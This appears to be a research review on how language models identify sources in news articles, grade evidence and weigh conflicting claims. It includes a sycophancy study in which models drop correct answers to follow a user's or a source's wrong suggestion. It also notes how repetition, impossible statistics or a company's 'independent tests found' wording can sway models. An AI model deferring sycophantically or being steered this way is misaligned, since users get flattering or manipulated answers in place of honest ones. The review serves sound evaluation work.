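GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 all missed a sentence in a story about voting rights that begins "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests". It has an ordinary verb but no quotation marks and no named source. The same three models missed "Wilcot stressed she was speaking as an individual", although Wilcot is named. Their instructions list more than twenty ways to signal an attribution, from "said" to "pleaded", but not "stressed". This is the pattern Newell and colleagues warned about in trained models, and it seems to persist in models with far more training data. Two examples are too few to show how common it is, and the benchmark doesn't report separate scores for each kind of wording.

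The misses on justifications matter more for grading. The voting story takes a figure of 4.6 million people from the Sentencing Project, "which studies the issue and advocates for restoration of voting rights". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet copied that clause correctly. It has the same structure as "Medisort, which sells the software", so these models could probably extract Medisort's interest too if it were stated right beside the name.

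One story says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about a research paper. The justification is that the *New York Times* had seen an email in which he did so. This kind of justification is less familiar, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 left the field blank, even though the instructions ask for such text. A reader who knows about the email has much better grounds to believe the story than one who thinks somebody described the complaint from memory.

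Some of the other errors are debatable. In the voting story, a man named King talks about what it means to vote. The students chose a passage about King's first chance to vote in 2024, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered that King was a former felon who had regained voting rights. The program marked this wrong, but many editors would accept it as a reason to quote King. The students' high agreement suggests that they learned a consistent rule in training, though not necessarily the only sensible one. The best score of 56% therefore probably understates how often models find some useful explanation, though it's hard to say by how much.

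### How far the scores apply to current models

Vincent and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off, so the models had to answer without working through the article first. Newer models have since replaced all 13. The team planned to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 next, but no newer results appear to be available as of December 2026.

Newer models would probably do better, although the evidence in the table is mixed. Gemini 2.5 scored about seven points higher than Gemini 1.5 on finding statements, but GPT-5 found fewer than GPT-4.1, and Claude 4 Sonnet found fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

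Instructions and choice of articles can matter as much as the model. Llama 3.1 405B found 53% of statements in the 2025 version of the benchmark and 65% in the 2026 version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 55% to 62%, and its score on justifications rose from 36% to 49%. The team had changed the prompt, the articles and the list of source types between versions, so the results don't show which change helped. Developers who want to use a current model for this task should test it on their own documents and prompts instead of relying on the published ranking.

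### Detecting unsourced claims

The Santa Clara annotations cover only statements with a source, so claim D, the unsourced figure of 2 million, would have no entry. A developer could treat every factual sentence that a model leaves out as unsourced, but this would wrongly flag a sourced sentence whenever the model missed its source.

Suppose a long article has 50 factual sentences with a source and 50 without, and the model never invents a source. If it recognises 84% of the sourced sentences, it flags 58 sentences as unsourced, 8 of them wrongly. If it recognises only 62%, it flags 69, and 19 of those flags, more than a quarter, are wrong. The wrong flags would fall mainly on sentences with sources like "several of them", which models tend to miss.

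Spangher and colleagues' data can't solve this problem either. They put facts of unknown origin in the same category as a reporter's own analysis and speculation, so a model trained on their labels would not learn to tell "about 2 million patients are affected" from "the ministry faces a difficult year". They also let annotators infer an unnamed source if the information could have come from only a few places, such as court filings. That is sensible for a curfew, but a model that does the same might attribute the 2 million figure to the health ministry because the article mentions the ministry and ministries publish such numbers, even though the newspaper gave no source for it.

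*FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) has a label for this kind of sentence. Its dataset contains 3,226 sentences from English-language news articles published between 2020 and 2022. The tag "Fact Without Appeal" marks a claim about the world, true or false, that doesn't rely on a source, while "Fact With Appeal" marks one that cites a source. Value judgements, questions and calls to action get neither tag. A system that used these tags could find the 2 million figure and say in the summary that the article gives no source for it, without attaching the same warning to every opinion.

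When a sentence cites a source, annotators also tag whether the source is named, whether it is quoted directly or paraphrased, and what credentials the article gives. They classify the source by how close it is to the events and whether it is a person. People close to the events are active participants, witnesses, or officials with legal or political power over what happens. Footage from the scene is classed as direct evidence. Sources further away are experts, expert documents such as studies, and news reports. Annotators leave the type blank if the sentence doesn't provide enough information.

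Applied to the hospital article, the two schemes would probably give these labels:

| Claim | Santa Clara | FactAppeal |
|---|---|---|
| A: 41-day wait | Named organisation or document | With appeal, named official |
| B: contract will end | Anonymous source | With appeal, unnamed, type blank |
| C: waits fall by 30% | Named organisation | With appeal, named active participant |
| D: 2 million patients | No entry | Without appeal |
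| E: fewer missed appointments | Document | With appeal, unnamed expert document |

FactAppeal separates the ministry from Medisort, which the Santa Clara types may not do. It can also record parts of a chain. One of its sentences quotes a missing crew member's brother, who spoke to a television channel, according to the AP news agency. The tags identify the brother as a witness, the channel as the recipient and AP as a news report. But if a sentence contains several sources and claims, the tags don't connect each source to its claim. For "the ministry puts the wait at 41 days and Medisort says it can cut that by 30%", a model could get every tag right and still mix up who said what.

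### When a quotation is not evidence

FactAppeal also has an unusual rule about quotations. One sentence reports that after a successful test flight, Elon Musk said, "One day Starship will land on the rusty sands of Mars." Mor-Lan and colleagues label it as a fact *without* appeal. Although the sentence has a named speaker, a reporting verb and quotation marks, it mainly reports that Musk made the remark, and the newspaper isn't citing him as an authority for a checkable fact.

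A tool that counted quotations as evidence would wrongly treat this sentence as having a source for a landing on Mars. It could make the same mistake if a longer version of the hospital article quoted Medisort's chief executive as saying "We will transform hospital care". The quotation would be good evidence of what the company promises, but almost no evidence that the promise will come true. Claim C is different because the article cites Medisort as its source for a specific, checkable number, although Medisort's word is weak support.

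The boundary is sometimes unclear. A forecast from a ministry's chief statistician looks much like Musk's remark, but the statistician may have based it on a tested model. Annotators applying the rule must decide what a sentence is mainly for, and two careful readers can disagree about that.

### How well models find unsourced facts

Mor-Lan and colleagues trained seven fairly small models on 70% of the sentences and tested them on 15%. The best, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, had a *macro-F1* of 0.73. This is the average of its F1 scores on 18 tags, with rare tags counting as much as common ones. RoBERTa, a much older model with 125 million parameters, reached 0.70. They tested no large commercial model, so 0.73 is not an upper limit on what today's models can do.

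Gemma's best result was on facts without appeal, with an F1 of 0.89. The agreement between the two annotators helps to put that in context. Over all tags it was 0.82 on the scale where 1 is perfect. In the sentences that both of them labelled, at least one annotator marked 511 words as part of an unsourced fact, and both marked 372 of those. Treating one annotator's labels as the answers and the other's as a model's output gives:

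F1 = 2 × 372 / (372 + 511) ≈ 0.84

On this tag, the model matched the labels about as well as the annotators matched each other, although the two figures come from different sentences. Gemma had more difficulty with source types, scoring 0.71 on officials and 0.54 on active participants, while the same calculation for the annotators gives 0.79 and 0.73. The annotators' figures for these types are based on fewer than 25 words each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

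Even if a system could find unsourced facts reliably, it would find too many to flag. In the dataset, facts stated without appeal to a source appear nearly twice as often as facts with one. *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles* (2024) estimates that only 47% of sentences in 90,000 news articles can be traced to a source. Many unsourced facts are harmless, such as the date of a meeting that the reporter attended, and a summary that flagged them all would be unreadable. A system would have to choose which ones deserve a warning, perhaps numbers and claims that somebody might dispute.

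The other problem is that FactAppeal treats each sentence on its own, while reporters often name a source once and keep using it. In an example from the Santa Clara instructions, one sentence cites the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, for a count of state voting proposals. The next begins "An Oregon proposal would allow felons to vote" and names no source. Taken alone, it looks unsourced, but the information very likely comes from the Brennan Center too.

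In the hospital article, the 2 million figure comes right after Medisort's claim. It may be the newspaper's own number, or it may be part of Medisort's sales pitch. "Unsourced" is the best available label, but a cautious model would also note that the figure may come from Medisort. If it does, the article doesn't disclose that the number comes from a source with a stake in it.

### No label for a source's interest

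None of the datasets described here records what a source gains if readers believe it. The Santa Clara scheme would put Medisort in the same category as a patients' charity, since both are named organisations. In FactAppeal, Medisort would probably be labelled an active participant, but so would a nurse who uses the software every day and earns nothing from its sale. PARC, PolNeAR and the dataset from Spangher and colleagues identify the source but don't record its motives.

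The free-text fields come closest to capturing the clause "which sells the software". It would fit the Santa Clara justification field because it explains Medisort's connection to the story. FactAppeal's field for source attributes is meant for titles and credentials, so annotators might reasonably leave the clause out, since selling a product is not really a credential for judging it. Copying the clause perfectly would not show that a model had assessed its significance.

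The missing label would take little work to add. The Santa Clara data already contain 109 annotations from named organisations, and annotators could mark each source as having an interest in the claim, having none, or unknown. A good test would also need articles that leave the interest unstated. If the hospital article had said only "Medisort says its software cuts waits by 30%", the word "its" would be the only clue that the company was describing its own product.

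## Can models tell strong evidence from weak?

A model that identifies Medisort as the software's seller still has to judge how much that weakens the 30% figure. Most of the data on this ability comes from medicine, where reviewers have graded thousands of studies and researchers can compare a model's grades with theirs. The models tested so far agree only modestly with reviewers and often grade evidence too low. But reviewers also agree poorly with one another on the more demanding scales, so low agreement doesn't always mean that the model's grades were unreasonable.

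### Grading a claim without its source

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 models to grade medical claims and also looked for signs of the grade inside the models. Anyone can download these models, which have between 0.6 and 70 billion weights, and inspect their internal numbers. The 20,611 graded claims came from four public sources:

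| Source | Claims | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | Its risk-of-bias score, split into three bands |
| Medical practices that a trial later overturned | 395 | How strong the support seemed beforehand |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | The panel's view of the evidence |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The panel's letter grade |

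Tayebi Arasteh converted all of these to one scale of high, moderate, low and very low. Trialstreamer supplies 96% of the claims and computes its score automatically, so the "correct" grade for most of the set is one program's ranking of trials against each other, which no reviewer has checked.

When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a formula that multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds the results to predict something about the sentence, in this case its grade. Fitting the coefficients doesn't change the model. Tayebi Arasteh fitted a probe for each model on 14,425 claims and tested it on 3,093 others.

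The main measure was the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the grade "high", this is the chance that the probe rates a random claim with that grade as more likely to be "high" than a random claim without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe 100%. Averaged over the four grades, the AUROCs of the 22 probes had a median of 71.8% and fell between 69.5% and 75.7%, with the smallest model's probe scoring highest.

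The models did much worse when they had to state a grade in words. The median model was right 22.2% of the time, or 21.8% after seeing eight examples, while random guessing among four grades would be right 25% of the time. These figures exclude models that gave no usable answers, such as those that chose the same grade almost every time.

The probes were correct about 47% of the time, but this comparison overstates how well they did. In the test set, 49% of claims are graded "low", so always answering "low" would be slightly more accurate than the typical probe. The probes had also learned from thousands of examples how common each grade was. Rank correlation is a fairer measure because it depends only on whether better-supported claims tend to get higher grades. It was 0.34 for the median probe and −0.03 for the median model's stated grades, where 0 means no relationship. The stated grades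 therefore contained almost no information about the labels.

### What the probes detect

The probes seem to have picked up mostly vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words and word fragments in each claim reached an AUROC of 78.9%, better than any of the probes, and adding the activations to it didn't help. The probes did pick up more than hedging, since they beat a classifier based on hedging, length and word rarity by 11 points. But a probe could do well by learning which subjects and phrases tend to go with good trials, without representing anything about why those trials are good.

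As expected, knowledge of that kind failed on new material. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three grading systems (Trialstreamer's bands and the two panels' scales) and tested them on the third. The AUROC fell to 52%, about chance. On medical topics left out of training, the median AUROC was 58%, and results ranged from 39% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The very high scores came from topics whose claims all had a single source with its own pattern of grades, so a probe could succeed by recognising the source.

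Another control tested whether the probes were detecting truth. In the full collection, well-supported claims are more often true, and the direction in the activations that tracks grade also predicted truth with an AUROC of 84%. Tayebi Arasteh then built a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, using the overturned practices as the false claims with strong support. On this set, the AUROC fell to 50%, which is chance level. This suggests that grade and truth are separate signals in these models. The evidence is limited, though, because nearly all the low-grade claims in the balanced set came from one database and the high-grade ones from others, so the "grade" direction may partly distinguish the databases.

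The larger limit for our question is that the models saw each claim on its own, as if they had to grade "Medisort's software cuts waits by 30%" without the article. A human expert could do that only by remembering the study or guessing from the wording. The experiment tests how well a model grades an isolated claim, but not whether it can grade one using a document that includes who made the claim and how they know. It also included no frontier model, and Tayebi Arasteh notes that other prompts might produce better grades.

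### Grading conclusions from a set of papers

Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) did start from the sources in *CalBrief*. They assembled 16 packages of papers on AI research topics, such as how to test web-browsing agents, and 96 conclusions that someone might draw from them. The labels, all checked by people, mark 61 conclusions as *moderate*, meaning the papers support them directly, and 35 as *weak*, meaning the support is partial, indirect or contested.

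Under the benchmark's main rule, narrow scope alone doesn't lower a claim's grade. Suppose a trial at one eye clinic found fewer missed appointments with Medisort's software. The claim "The software reduced missed appointments at an eye clinic" could be graded moderate, because it claims no more than the trial measured. On the same evidence, "The software reduces missed appointments in hospitals" would be graded weak.

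This table shows how often each method chose the right label, along with its macro-F1 across the two labels:

| Method | Correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "moderate" | 64% | 0.39 |
| Kimi-K2.6, asked directly | 69% | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.1, asked directly | 65% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, asked directly | 64% | 0.44 |
| CalBrief pipeline | 3% | 0.04 |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash had macro-F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.62 when they chose between the two labels. All six models therefore separated the grades better than always giving the same label would, but not well enough to make any single label reliable.

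The pipeline uses a model to record each paper's role and the gaps in the evidence, then applies fixed rules to choose a grade. It marked down 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions, often because the package had no evidence from wider settings, a reason the benchmark's rule forbids. It could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", neither of which could count as correct.

Those two extra options caused much of the poor performance. When Fu and colleagues offered them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash without the pipeline, the average macro-F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.22. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since "uncertain" is a reasonable answer for a poorly supported conclusion. When the researchers counted both extra answers as "weak", Claude's best result rose to 0.65, above the 0.56 it got with two labels, but GPT-4o and Gemini still did slightly worse than with two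 labels. A developer who adds an "uncertain" grade should expect models to use it often, and should decide beforehand what it means.

The benchmark is small, and two annotators independently labelled the strength of only 12 conclusions. They agreed on all 12, which is encouraging, but the agreement rate could easily change with a larger sample.

### Rating the risk of bias in a clinical trial

In other studies, models rate full papers on their *risk of bias*, the flaws in a trial's conduct that count against it under GRADE. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, has a tool for this called RoB 2. The rater answers 22 questions, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. Flowcharts turn the answers into a rating for each of five areas, and then an overall rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. With the older RoB 1, the rater judges each area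 directly.

These studies mostly report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 60% of trials and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 on 200 trials in spring 2025 and compared the models' ratings with published ones. The review article *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* collects results for earlier versions of ChatGPT. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, did a small check of human agreement in which two experts answered the RoB 2 questions for the same 20 papers.

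| Comparison | Tool | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Four models and published ratings (Nyrhi and colleagues) | RoB 1 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Four models and published ratings (Nyrhi and colleagues) | RoB 2 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| ChatGPT-4 and Cochrane authors, 157 trials | RoB 2 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT-4o and published ratings, 100 trials | RoB 2 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT-4o and published ratings, 61 trials in newborns | RoB 2 | 0.43 |
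| Trained reviewers with one another, as cited by Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Two experts, individual questions (Chintalapati and colleagues) | RoB 2 | 0.40 |

On RoB 2, models agree with published ratings about as poorly as reviewers agree with one another. The two experts' agreement of 0.40 was on single questions, which are easier than an overall rating, and both experts worked with suggestions from a language model, which may have made their answers more alike. Separate teams of experts also disagree. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), three experienced reviewers' ratings differed significantly from those Cochrane authors had published for the same trials.

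Two raters can each have a kappa of 0.15 with a third for different reasons, so similar kappas don't show that the models are as good as reviewers. Nyrhi and colleagues found that the models' errors shifted towards "some concerns" and "high risk" compared with the published ratings. Chintalapati and colleagues saw the same tendency in older models, which often answered "no information" when the paper contained the answer. The models were also inconsistent between sessions. When a second researcher repeated the RoB 2 ratings in a new session, kappa between a model's two sets of answers was only 0.34 to 0.52.

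Models do better when the question is simpler. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026), when answers had two levels, three models matched human reviewers about 93% to 98% of the time in two of the five RoB 2 areas. They matched much less often when they had to choose the exact severity. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* (2025), a model had a kappa above 0.60 on every item of a yes-or-no checklist for reviews. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini-3Pro agreed completely with reviewers on standard formatting items in rheumatology papers, but less on complex questions of method.

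For the hospital article, this favours asking a model for the separate fields of the record rather than a single grade. A reader can check in the text whether the article says who funded the study, but trained people might disagree about whether to grade the evidence low or very low.

The amount of text a model sees also affects its accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in Chintalapati and colleagues' test, had a micro-F1 score (here roughly the share of correct answers) of 0.60 when it saw only the paragraph most similar to each question and 0.71 when it saw the whole paper. Retrieval systems that fetch only short passages may lose accuracy in the same way.

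### When the steps don't fit the rating

A model can also reach a rating that doesn't follow from its own answers. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the RoB 2 questions, rate each area and give an overall rating. A program then checked each step against the official rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model. Its overall rating followed from its area ratings 99.6% of the time, and its area ratings followed from its answers 87.6% of the time, but only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish.

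Most of that fall is simple arithmetic. An assessment has five areas, and one slip spoils it. If slips were independent, the chance of getting all five right would be:

0.876⁵ ≈ 0.52

The 45.1% measures consistency with the rules and not agreement with reviewers, so a model could score 100% and still misread every paper.

An easy way to fix this problem is to have the model answer the questions and an ordinary program apply the flowcharts. Chintalapati and colleagues built their system this way, and Huang and colleagues report that enforcing the rules improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. CalBrief's fixed rules made its grades worse, but those rules conflicted with the standard that people had used for the labels, whereas Cochrane's flowcharts are part of the standard.

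However, a flowchart can't fix a wrong answer to one of the questions. Huang and colleagues also used 1,048 older RoB 1 judgements that included the text justifying each rating. Even when a model picked out nearly the same text, it gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases.

### Grading a whole body of evidence

Automated tools handle some parts of a GRADE rating much better than others. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026) reports that EvidenceGRADEr, a trained classifier, had an F1 of 0.78 on risk of bias but 0.31 on whether results disagree with one another. Another tool reached 97% accuracy on imprecision, which it assessed from the number of participants, and 73% on risk of bias. Its overall grades matched human reviewers' grades 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. The group that maintains GRADE is developing an official tool, GRADErater, and *AI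 enabled GRADE* (2026) lists human oversight among its principles.

*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system based on language models that graded 4,347 medical papers from A to F. The system scores eight aspects of each study, including funding and conflicts of interest, and links its judgements to passages in the text. Vowels and Cummins checked the facts it extracts against expert annotations, but not its grades. It identified the funder correctly in 22 of 27 results papers and 17 of 28 trial protocols, so its scores for conflicts of interest are sometimes based on wrong information. A grade averaged over eight aspects can also hide a fatal flaw, and separate checks can rule out a paper whatever its grade. These checks led the system to reject, as supporting evidence, 72 of the 280 papers graded A.

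In all these studies, researchers explicitly asked the models to rate evidence. Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, instead gave 24 models the studies behind published reviews and asked what the evidence showed. Unlike the human experts, none of the models was sceptical enough about low-quality findings. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model may well be too harsh when asked to grade a study and too trusting when asked for an answer.

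## Do models give more weight to better-sourced claims?

A model that grades Medisort's 30% figure as weak may still rely on it when a hospital manager asks whether to buy the software. Experiments on this usually give a model conflicting claims and measure which one its answer follows. Models favour a government agency over a stranger, and they follow a source more often if the prompt describes it as accurate. But repeated text or a precise-looking statistic can outweigh these signals. There is little direct evidence on how models treat a company's claims about its own product.

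### What swayed models in 2024

An early test used contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages on both sides and gave models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

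The winning paragraphs tended to be closest to the question in wording and subject. Adding a line at the top to say that the text was about the question substantially raised a paragraph's win rate, although the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references had little effect or made the paragraph slightly less convincing.

Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate each paragraph's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. These ratings hardly matched the win rates, so a developer can't find out what a model will rely on by asking it. The experiment left out web addresses and publication dates, so it tested the content of the evidence but mostly not the publisher's identity.

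### Government, newspaper or stranger

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each came from an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. The researchers invented both the facts and the sources so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training, which isolated the effect of the source.

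They measured how much the sources changed the model's choice:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

For example, a model might give one of two dates of birth a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If the chance rises to 62% when a civil registry is the source for that date and a social media user is the source for the other, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points.

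All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. In their combined ranking, government came first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title or age made little difference.

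When two social media users each supplied a copy of the same table, the ranking reversed and every model preferred their version to the government's, with an average shift of about 34 points. The repetition mattered more than the number of supporters. Printing one user's table twice shifted the preference by 30 points, even though the second copy added no new source. Naming both users above a single copy shifted it by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version.

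The models therefore got both cases at least partly wrong. They gave little weight to a second person's agreement, which is some evidence if that person found out independently, and a lot of weight to a second copy of the same text, which adds no evidence. A search for news of the cancelled contract could mislead a model if it returned several copies of the agency story, which all go back to one anonymous official.

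Telling models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

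The ranking supports only limited conclusions. The models had to choose between two tables without writing out any reasoning, though most still chose one when they were allowed to answer that the question had no answer. None of the four source types was a company, so the results don't establish whether Medisort would rank above or below the insider. When asked directly which source was more credible, the models contradicted their earlier choices in 38 of 195 comparisons, which supports Wan and colleagues' finding about stated ratings.

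### When the prompt states how accurate a source is

A source's type is only a rough guide to its reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told models how reliable a source was. They took multiple-choice questions that four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) could answer correctly, and added a sentence in which a source endorsed a plausible wrong answer. In one version, the sentence said that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The higher the percentage, the more often the models switched from the correct answer to the source's.

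That is the right direction, even though it led to wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options, the model is right 80% of the time and the source is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the chance that the source is right is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

A model with no information about which of them is wrong should switch. With a source that is right half the time, the same calculation gives 0.20, and the model should keep its answer. A good test of weighting therefore checks whether the change was reasonable given the information in the prompt, as well as whether the final answer was correct.

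The kind of source mattered too. A professor or a textbook swayed the models far more often than the user's own opinion did, and an unsupported opinion from the user swayed them somewhat more than one from a friend. An answer from a lookup tool was particularly influential, and most models followed it nearly as often when the user only reported that the tool had given it. A company could exploit this trust in reported sources by writing "independent tests found" above its own figures.

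Models also differ in how readily they change their answers. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 would look much better on a test that measured only resistance to users, but it also rejected most of the well-sourced corrections.

Making a model more resistant to users' claims can also make it less responsive to credible sources. Prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them accept credible sources less often. When Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small open models, the models also became less responsive to experts and reference works. A developer who wants a model to rely less on Medisort has to check that it still accepts the ministry's figures.

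### The same answer from more evidence

Two studies can report the same result but deserve different weight because one has more data. Suppose, for example, that someone tosses a coin with no prior view about whether it is biased. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, their best estimate of the chance of heads is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 0.5 for both one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first estimate to 3/5 = 0.60, but the second only to 22/43 ≈ 0.51.

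Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this to separate what a model believes from how much evidence it treats the belief as resting on. They gave nine open-weight models either a full record of tosses or a summary of the counts, then added new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved:

weight = number of new tosses × (influence of the old evidence / influence of the new tosses)

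With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a perfect reasoner gives the old tosses an influence of 64/82 and the new ones an influence of 16/82. The weight is then 16 × 64/16 = 64, the actual number of old tosses.

Without written reasoning, the models often gave the 64 tosses a weight far from 64. The weights ranged from 20 to 53 when the models saw the full record, and from 9 to 151 when they saw only the counts. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than one with 8 billion. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and gave the tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw the full record or only the counts.

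Some newer commercial models do well here. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the record a weight near 64, although Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

Li and colleagues also gave the models a source's claim about the coin's chance of heads, and told them that the source's earlier reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. A careful reader would give the 55% source's claim less weight from the start, and abandon it sooner if new tosses contradicted it. Of the six models in this comparison, only Qwen3 32B did both. Gemma 3 27B initially accepted the stated chance in full from either source.

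For the hospital article, this suggests that mentioning a study's size may not be enough. A model could repeat that the appointment study had 60 patients and still treat the result as if it came from 6,000. Having the model write out the sample size and what follows from it before it answers may help, though a newspaper article rarely allows a calculation as exact as the one for a coin.

### Methods and statistics in a workplace thread

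Sources usually describe their methods and quote statistics but don't give an accuracy score, so the reader has to judge whether the methods and statistics are sound. Pradhan and Goley tested models on this judgment with the workplace chat threads described earlier. In each thread, a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party estimate the same number, and someone asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. The number is a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the share of a county's residents who have a disease.

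The analyst's message came in six versions:

- the estimate alone
- a suitable method without statistics
- the suitable method with valid statistics
- the suitable method with impossible statistics
- jargon from an unsuitable method without statistics
- the same jargon with statistics

The *Source Preference Index* measures how far the model's estimate moves from the other sources towards the analyst:

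index = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

Suppose the analyst puts retention at 75% and the others put it at 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. If the model answers 65%, the index is (65 − 46) / (75 − 46) ≈ 0.66. An index of 0 means the model gave the others' average, and 1 means it gave the analyst's figure.

Across six models and more than a million trials, describing the method made a large difference. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with the bare estimate. Unsuitable jargon had little effect, so technical language alone doesn't explain the increase. It was also reasonable to give more weight to the source that explained its method, since the other sources in the thread explained little or nothing.

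The problem was that impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. That percentage covers only what the statistics added to the effect of describing the method. For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.47.

The models might have moved towards the analyst's estimate just because it was a number in the prompt. To check, Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the most credible source without estimating anything. The models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of cases when the message contained impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when it contained only the estimate.

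### How the results differ between scenarios

The results behind the 74% average vary widely. This table compares two of the models. The last three columns show how much of the four sources' total influence on the estimate came from the analyst, where 25% would mean equal influence.

| Scenario and model | Found the flaw when shown the claim alone | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
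|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Advertising, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Advertising, GPT-5.4 | 23% | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Disease, Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

In the retention scenario, where the analyst's confidence interval was far too narrow, adding the impossible statistics gave the analyst almost no more weight than describing the method alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. These models discounted the bad numbers, but arguably not enough, because an impossible interval is also a reason to doubt the rest of the analyst's work.

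The advertising flaw was much harder to spot. The analyst compared 7 regions that had the advertisements with 7 that didn't, and reported a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the advertisements did nothing) of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions from 14, so the p-value could not have been lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. Most models missed this even when they saw the claim alone, so the scenario mainly shows a gap in their statistical knowledge.

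The disease scenario is the best evidence that models can identify a flaw in a claim and still fail to discount the claim. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and cases in clinics, which is higher than such noisy measurements allow. Five of the six models identified this flaw in at least 75% of their reviews. Yet in the chat thread, all six gave the analyst more influence when the reported correlation was 0.97 than when it was a realistic 0.71.

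The reviews may make the models look more alert than they are, because the prompt asked for statistical issues and the models criticised every valid claim too. In the threads, where nobody asked them to look for such issues, the three Claude models questioned the impossible interval in 15% to 29% of their written reasoning about retention, and in under 7% for the other two scenarios. Even when they did, they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of cases.

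### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley also fitted linear probes to the activations of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. A probe trained in one scenario to distinguish suitable from unsuitable methods also worked in the others, with an average AUROC of 83% for Qwen and 92% for OLMo. A probe for valid and impossible numbers reached only 52% and 56%, close to chance. But when the models were given only the analyst's claim, the same kind of probe could separate valid from impossible numbers across scenarios, although it reversed the two labels for some pairs of scenarios.

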